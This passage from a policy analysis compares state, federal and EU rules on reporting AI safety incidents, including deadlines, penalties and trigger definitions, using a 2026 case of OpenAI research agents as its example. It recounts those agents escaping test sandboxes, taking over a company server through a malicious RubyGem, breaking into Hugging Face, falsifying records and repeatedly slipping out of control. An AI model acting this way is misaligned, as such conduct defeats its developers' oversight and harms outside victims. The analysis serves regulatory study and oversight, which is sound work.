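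Staff may also see the facts but file them as a research finding, as OpenAI mostly did with misalignment before July. This label makes no difference under New York's second starting point if the facts are sufficient. Under California's law, a company could argue that its researchers had discovered an interesting behavior but not an incident. That argument is weak if someone has been hurt and the facts plainly fit the definition, but it is stronger for deception, because researchers may know what a model did without having considered whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely. The Code's deadline runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. This is usually obvious from the start in the provider's own tests, so filing the event as research shouldn't delay the deadline.

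### When reports on the Hugging Face attack would have been due

The table gives the last day for each report, assuming that the attack was reportable under all these laws and that New York's and Illinois's laws were already in force. It uses calendar days, with no allowance for weekends, and the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| If the clock started with | California | New York and Illinois | Code of Practice |
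|---|---|---|---|
| First internal signs, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| Internal alarm, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 31 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Attribution to OpenAI, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The first two rows cover reports of agents escaping their sandboxes, since the attack itself didn't begin until 11 July. Those reports could have been very useful, but they would have been due only if the escapes were reportable in their own right. If the deadlines ran from the June alarm, New York and Illinois would have heard 11 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and California's report would have been due on the second day of the attack.

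The third row has the weakest legal basis, because no deadline in these laws runs from a victim's announcement. That row would apply only if the announcement, together with what OpenAI already knew, revealed that its model was involved.

A developer would be most likely to defend attribution as the starting point. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. On that basis, every deadline in the table falls after 21 July, when OpenAI told the public. Cal OES could therefore have read about the attack in the news two weeks before California's deadline entitled it to a report.

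Starting the clock at attribution instead of at the first signs delays every report by 55 days. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline brings a report forward by only 12 days. A legislature that wants earlier warnings would therefore gain more by starting the clock earlier than by shortening the deadline.

A separate deadline would have applied to the takeover of OpenAI's own server through the malicious RubyGem, the step that came closest to meeting the deception category. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 19 or 20 July and could recognize its own server without a victim's help, so a report to California would have been due on 3 or 4 August.

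### What the authority receives

California requires very little information. The EU's template follows the longer list in the Code of Practice.

| Subject | SB 53's required items | The Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the incident | Start and end dates |
| Events | A short and plain statement | The chain of events |
| Grounds for reporting | Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | The harm, and who suffered it |
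| Model | Whether the incident was associated with internal use | Which model, and the evidence of its involvement |
| Response | None | What the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities |
| Cause | None | A root cause analysis, including safeguards that failed or that something bypassed |
| Earlier signs | None | Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses |

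OpenAI could have met California's requirements for reporting the Hugging Face attack in about four sentences, giving the dates, a brief description of the break-in, the reason it qualified as a reportable incident and confirmation that the models were in internal use. It could have left out the name GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of agents that took part and the alarm in June. Under the Code, a full report should have named the model and included the June alarm, because related near misses must be covered too.

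SB 53's four items are a minimum, so Cal OES can add questions to its form. The New York office that receives reports can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and could use that power to ask for more. The server addresses and accounts an agent used would be useful additions. Neither list includes them, but a hosting company or another victim would need them to recognize the same agent.

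In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. Early accounts are often wrong. For example, OpenAI announced on 23 July, incorrectly, that it had stopped all work on the research models behind the attack. If a company had made such a statement in an incident report in good faith, the reporting provision would not clearly have required the company to correct it.

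The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the Hugging Face incident counted as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI stopped the last version, the final report would have been due by 27 September. By then, the outside investigators had published their findings about the agents' falsified records, which a California report filed by 4 August could have left out.

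### Confidentiality, sharing and the yearly report

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will also have confidential reporting channels. The AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that the AI Office receives. California's legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold from the public a description of how an agent got out of its sandbox, at least until other developers have fixed the same weakness, but those developers need to be told about it.

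SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, all of which are potential reasons not to share. New York's office may weigh similar risks, but it must also consider how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It may send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include Cal OES and perhaps the AI Office, and it must consider sending them to New York's attorney general. Neither state's list of recipients includes victims, hosting companies or other developers.

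The public will see California's system mainly through a yearly report. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, so it may be hard to describe even one incident without revealing whose model was involved, and the office may publish little more than a count.

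That count could be zero, since the state learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary disclosures, as Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified in August. If the first yearly report contains no incidents despite the summer's events, that will be fairly strong evidence that the definition is too narrow, that companies aren't complying, or both. New York's yearly report, due from 2028, can be more informative because it must also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use it to discuss near misses that no developer had to report.

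### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 has a second confidential channel that doesn't depend on an incident. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries. New York will have the same duty, but its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) reports that large developers there must also send regular summaries to the state's emergency management agency.

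This channel suits sighting A, an unreleased model acting outside its test environment, better than incident reporting does. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". An agent escaping its sandbox is an obvious example, and the developer doesn't have to show that the agent injured anyone.

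The timing could also have worked well in 2026. A company that started a three-month cycle when SB 53 took effect would have sent its second summary around 1 July, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face. That summary could have mentioned the agents that reached the internet in May and the message board that staff found on 27 June. But it could hardly have explained the danger, because the leaders of OpenAI's response did not yet understand it.

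The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assesses nothing in a given quarter may have nothing to send. Developers decide in their own frameworks how to assess the risk, and they do not have to attach logs or list every escape. Snow's testimony suggests that the state had not learned of the incidents from these summaries before the companies disclosed them.

Even good summaries would leave out most of the other sightings, because they involve use outside the company. Examples are stolen weights running on a stranger's server, a customer's abandoned agent and an agent that rents its own servers. For escapes during tests, however, a quarterly count of how often agents got around their restrictions would show whether the problem was growing, even if no single escape was reportable.

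### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to send its internal-use summaries or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and bars private lawsuits over violations of the act. Illinois's penalties likewise apply only to large developers.

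A large company that hid three reportable incidents could therefore face penalties of up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, if each counted as a separate violation. Neither state's penalty clause adds a daily fine, so the maximum is the same whether a report is a day or a year late. However, a court would probably consider the longer delay more severe.

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, and California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. California's fine is unlikely to be a major reason for such a company to report. The company may worry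 more that a hidden incident will come out later and lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit on other grounds.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, but not under SB 53. The complaint's two claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (see also Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

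The public nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public from testing powerful models without enough safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Stanciuc reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading users and the public about its testing. The state is seeking an injunction, an order to stop the harm, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

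The choice of laws makes sense because Cal OES had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and neither of the two claims requires the state to prove that a critical safety incident occurred. Both claims also allow a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. SB 53 does ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to part of the accusation, but statements about ordinary testing practices might not concern catastrophic risk. The ban also excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

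OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

### Whether anyone would notice a missing report

According to Stanciuc, the complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No reporting law had brought this information to light. The figure gives a rough idea of how many such events can happen inside one company without the state hearing of them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke SB 53, because a loss of control by itself is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

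Even a subpoena may not produce a complete list of incidents. Johnson reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and provided "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states also seeking answers about the same attack.

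Cal OES has weaker powers than the attorney general. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies verify their claims. But the statute doesn't give Cal OES its own power to inspect logs or demand documents about an incident that nobody has reported. It also doesn't require developers to keep records of events they decided not to report, so the evidence may be gone by the time someone asks for it. Signatories to the EU's Code must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and the AI Office can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

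Victims, journalists and employees are the people most likely to expose a missing report. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymized figures on disclosures from covered employees. If those figures showed many disclosures while Cal OES's report showed no incidents, the legislature would have reason to investigate. A report filed in only one jurisdiction could also suggest that one is missing elsewhere, though the definitions differ enough that a company might have to report an incident to the EU but not to California.

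Illinois will add a more regular check by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Skadden), starting on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine). An auditor who can read a company's internal incident logs could compare them with the reports it filed and question its reasons for leaving events out. This would be especially useful when an agent escapes a test but never leaves the company's network. Such an incident has no outside victim, so until the audits begin, the state will probably learn of a missing report only if an employee discloses it.

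## Wider definitions that were dropped or have been proposed

California and New York both considered broader definitions of a reportable incident before settling on the current one. Three earlier texts would have required a developer to report an escape of model weights even if nobody was hurt. Two of them also covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request.

### Three earlier definitions

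The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights
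- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or help cause critical harm

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, counted as critical harm if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident or of having facts that would support a reasonable belief that it had occurred.

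New York's legislature used almost the same list in the RAISE bill it passed in June 2025. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, AGORA archive copy). A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The bill also counted some distilled models as frontier models, which would have closed a gap in the current state laws.

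An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made any unauthorized access to model weights, or any exfiltration of them, reportable without further conditions, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft also covered loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage of any amount, and any deception of the developer that served to subvert the developer's controls, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception. It did not list autonomous behavior as such.

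| Text | Model acting without a user's request | Escape of weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Same condition |
| RAISE bill, June 2025 | Reportable if it gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk | Same condition |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Not listed, but loss of control is reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Always reportable |
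| Current state laws | Not listed, but loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |

### Who narrowed the wording, and why

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024, objecting mainly to which models it covered. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public false confidence, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California had written to him opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

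SB 53 lost its broader definition of a critical safety incident between July and early September 2025. In its September analysis, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limits certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee does not attribute the new incident definition to any one opponent.

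Opponents complained in 2025 of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. None of these complaints specifically concerns counting incidents before anyone is hurt. The committee's analysis describes the reporting system as a way to have potential harms "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". That aim fits the July draft much better than the version the committee described, which makes a stolen model reportable only after it has hurt someone.

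The changes came late. The San Francisco Public Press reports that, at a press event that November, Senator Wiener seemed unfamiliar with significant revisions to his bill.

New York's wording changed because Governor Hochul wanted to use California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that she said the original act was not specific enough. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, the "reasonable belief" standard and a new state office, but not their definition of an incident. New York will therefore get reports of the same few events as California, but sooner. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author, said he and his colleagues had been up against technology and venture capital companies trying to write their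 own safety laws.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because the bill had several ways to trigger a report. At least two of them fit, since nobody had asked the agents to break into another company and their escape from OpenAI's sandbox looks like a critical failure of technical controls. SB 1047 didn't require deception and had no exception for evaluations, so OpenAI couldn't have used either point to avoid reporting.

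Read literally, SB 1047 applied only if the incident itself made critical harm more likely. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack revealed a danger that already existed, and that the world was no less safe once the agents were stopped and the stolen passwords replaced. The damage was also far below $500 million, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. But the agents, with nobody supervising them, had done something that would be a crime if a person had done it, and a larger attack of that kind was one of the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

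Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain, and the case for a report is stronger than under SB 53. New York's June 2025 wording would have been easier to apply because it required only evidence of an increased risk, which the attack provided.

Of the three, SB 53's July 2025 draft would have been the most likely to require a report. The agents' takeover of an OpenAI server through a malicious RubyGem probably counted as deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and under that draft OpenAI couldn't have avoided a report by arguing that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The theft of code and passwords from Hugging Face might also have counted as property damage from a loss of control. The September 2025 amendments may have mattered more for this incident than the 2024 veto, which Wiener blames.

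SB 1047 could also have produced an earlier report. OpenAI's staff saw in May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If that escape met the risk condition, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed more than a month before the attack.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that mandatory audits would have been another benefit of SB 1047. The bill would have required them every year from January 2026, so an outside auditor might already have been checking how OpenAI tested its models.

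### SB 1047 and an agent that harms nobody

If an agent quietly rents servers without being asked and harms nobody, its behavior fits the first item on SB 1047's list. But renting a server is poor evidence that mass casualties or $500 million in damage have become more likely. The bill's reporting duty also covered copies of a model only if the developer controlled them, so it would have excluded an agent running on downloaded weights.

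SB 1047 had two other provisions that could have helped people trace such an agent. Before putting a model to use beyond training and testing, developers would have had to take reasonable care that others could reliably attribute the model's actions to it. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to record some customers' identities, payment details and internet addresses. SB 1047 is the only one of the state texts that put duties on the companies an agent might rent computing power from.

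The rule for cluster operators would have missed most agents, however. It applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which at the time meant more than 10^26 operations. The smallest cluster it covered could perform 10^20 operations per second, so a customer would have needed the whole cluster at full speed for:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

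An agent that rents a few ordinary servers would come nowhere near this.

### Proposals since July 2026

The most detailed proposal is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes the states' definition of a critical safety incident and removes the injury conditions, so unauthorized access to weights, their exfiltration and "loss of control" of a frontier model would all be reportable even if they caused no injury. Only the deception category would still require a materially increased catastrophic risk.

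A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask to receive copies. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately and carry a penalty of up to $1 million, so reporting 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

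*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, interprets the bill as making any escape from a testing sandbox reportable. Its author is not a lawyer, but the interpretation seems reasonable, since the loss-of-control category sets no minimum level of harm. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off.

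On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53's reporting duty already applies to unreleased frontier models, so the new elements are the monitoring and the kind of incident. Monitoring would not produce reports to the state unless the legislature also added this conduct to the list of critical safety incidents.

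The word "could" broadens OpenAI's wording, so an attempted break-in might qualify. But the wording is also closely tailored to the Hugging Face attack. The takeover of OpenAI's own server would not count because the server did not belong to a third party. The edits to the German wiki would not count either, because anyone could edit it and the agents are not known to have taken confidential information from it.

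On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The rule would cover released models as well as those in testing, but it would apply only when an agent had carried out a hack.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has been harmed. More generally, they would decide which incidents must be reported by how much a report is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Their examples are unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also want agencies to be able to investigate, since officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event.

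The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* sets a goal in its summary rather than a definition. The goal is for developers to report sufficient information on serious incidents to the government. How it would apply to either kind of agent therefore depends on what California counts as serious. Michael Chen, a member of the paper's writing group, has since joined Cal OES, the office that receives the reports.

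| Proposal | Break-in like the one at Hugging Face | Agent that rents servers and harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Possibly, if the developer has lost control of the model |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the model is in training or testing | No |
| Hugging Face's chief executive | Yes | No |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Probably, as a loss of control or an unexpected event |

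All four definitions would easily cover the break-in. The quiet agent is harder to cover because even the broadest proposals depend on what "control" means. A developer that can still close an absent user's account may not have lost control, and it never controlled a downloaded copy in the first place. A legislature that wanted such agents reported would do better to describe the behavior itself, such as an agent acquiring money or computing power without any person's authorization.

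### The case for narrow triggers

A broad definition could produce more reports than anyone can use. Without the risk condition, SB 1047's phrase about behavior "other than at the request of a user" would cover a coding agent that tidied up a file nobody had mentioned. Developers would have to report trivial mistakes, and officials might overlook a serious escape among the reports.

This is a good argument against reporting every unrequested action, but a weaker one against reporting every loss of control. By the state's account, OpenAI had more than 80 during testing. If five developers each had 80 such events in a year, the total would be:

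5 × 80 = 400 reports a year, or about eight a week

A small office could read eight short reports a week if its staff understood them. The actual number of reports could be much higher, since companies may count these events differently and developers are running more agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest defining incidents more broadly when reports take less work. A law that requires only a date and a short description can cover more kinds of incident than one that requires a full investigation.

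Cost is another concern. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said OpenAI's proposal would add costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones, though he also thinks the protections may be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs. But most of the cost Kimura describes comes from staff, monitoring technology and review committees. A developer that already knows about an incident can answer California's four questions in an afternoon, so his objection is mainly a reason to be careful about mandatory monitoring.

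Companies also worry that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to get out of a sandbox. This is a strong objection to immediate public disclosure of every incident, which is one way to read the demand from Hugging Face's chief executive. It is a weaker objection to confidential reports, which California and New York already exempt from their public records laws. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear assurances of confidentiality, but want agencies to be able to pass the information to people who can act on it.

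The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem about risk assessments. If a duty to report applies only when a company has done an assessment, and nothing requires the assessment to be thorough, the company gains by doing a poor one or none. The same problem applies to searches of old logs for escaped agents, such as the one OpenAI did in September.

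Narrowing the trigger reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Under the current deception category, a company that never investigates whether its model was hiding something has a better excuse for not reporting. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymize reports, so that finding a problem doesn't immediately expose them to punishment. OpenAI's monitoring proposal could also help, despite its narrow definition of an incident, because it would require developers to look for problems.

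A short deadline can also distract the people who are trying to stop an agent. Arnold and Llerena would let developers save many incidents for a periodic report, or would require only a brief notice at first and the details once the danger has passed. This makes sense for an escape the developer has already contained, but less so for stolen weights or an agent still running on outside servers, where the authorities may be able to help only if they hear about it quickly.

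Arnold and Llerena's main argument against narrow triggers is that the government would learn little from a law limited to mass harm, because a disaster that kills 50 people will be in the news anyway. The developer's private knowledge is most useful before such a disaster, when only its logs show that something has gone wrong.

### What became of the proposals

None of these proposals had changed a reporting trigger by early December 2026.

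OpenAI made its request in Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported on 31 August that the legislature had approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The bill has since become law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. But it adds a separate chapter to the Government Code and does not change SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards when they questioned AI executives at a hearing in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

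New York last changed its definition in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack, with an amendment that adopted California's wording. In the EU, the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the existing AI Act, and the European Commission has yet to finish the guidance on serious incidents that could settle part of it.

A House bill from June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities rather than incidents (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). By September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of the 11 would require incident reports and outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets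 in January 2027. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a chance for national legislation early in that Congress.

A federal law could also stop states from requiring reports. An earlier bipartisan draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress combined such a block with the FRONTIER Act's definition, more incidents would be reportable than under the current state laws. If it kept the block but narrowed the definition, as California did in 2025, states couldn't require reports of the incidents left out.

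### Who can change the trigger without a new law

Newsom's office answered criticism of the 2024 veto by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident", the term that determines which incidents must be reported. The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt any change the department recommends.

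Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make binding rules, but only about which developers the law covered. Restoring that power would not by itself widen the range of incidents that must be reported.

Cal OES has one indirect way to broaden reporting, which is to designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of California's reporting rules. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Cal OES designated it, developers that chose to follow it would report under its broader definition, but others could keep using California's narrower one.

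New York's new office will have more latitude because it can make rules under the RAISE Act. It could define "deceptive techniques" to include falsified logs, or specify that a model's unauthorized break-in at an outside company demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such rules would make an attack like the one on Hugging Face much easier to classify as reportable, though the attack would still have to involve deceiving the developer. The office probably couldn't require reports of every loss of control, because a rule can't remove the statute's injury condition. An agent that quietly rents servers without deceiving its developer would not meet the reporting trigger unless the legislature amended the statute.
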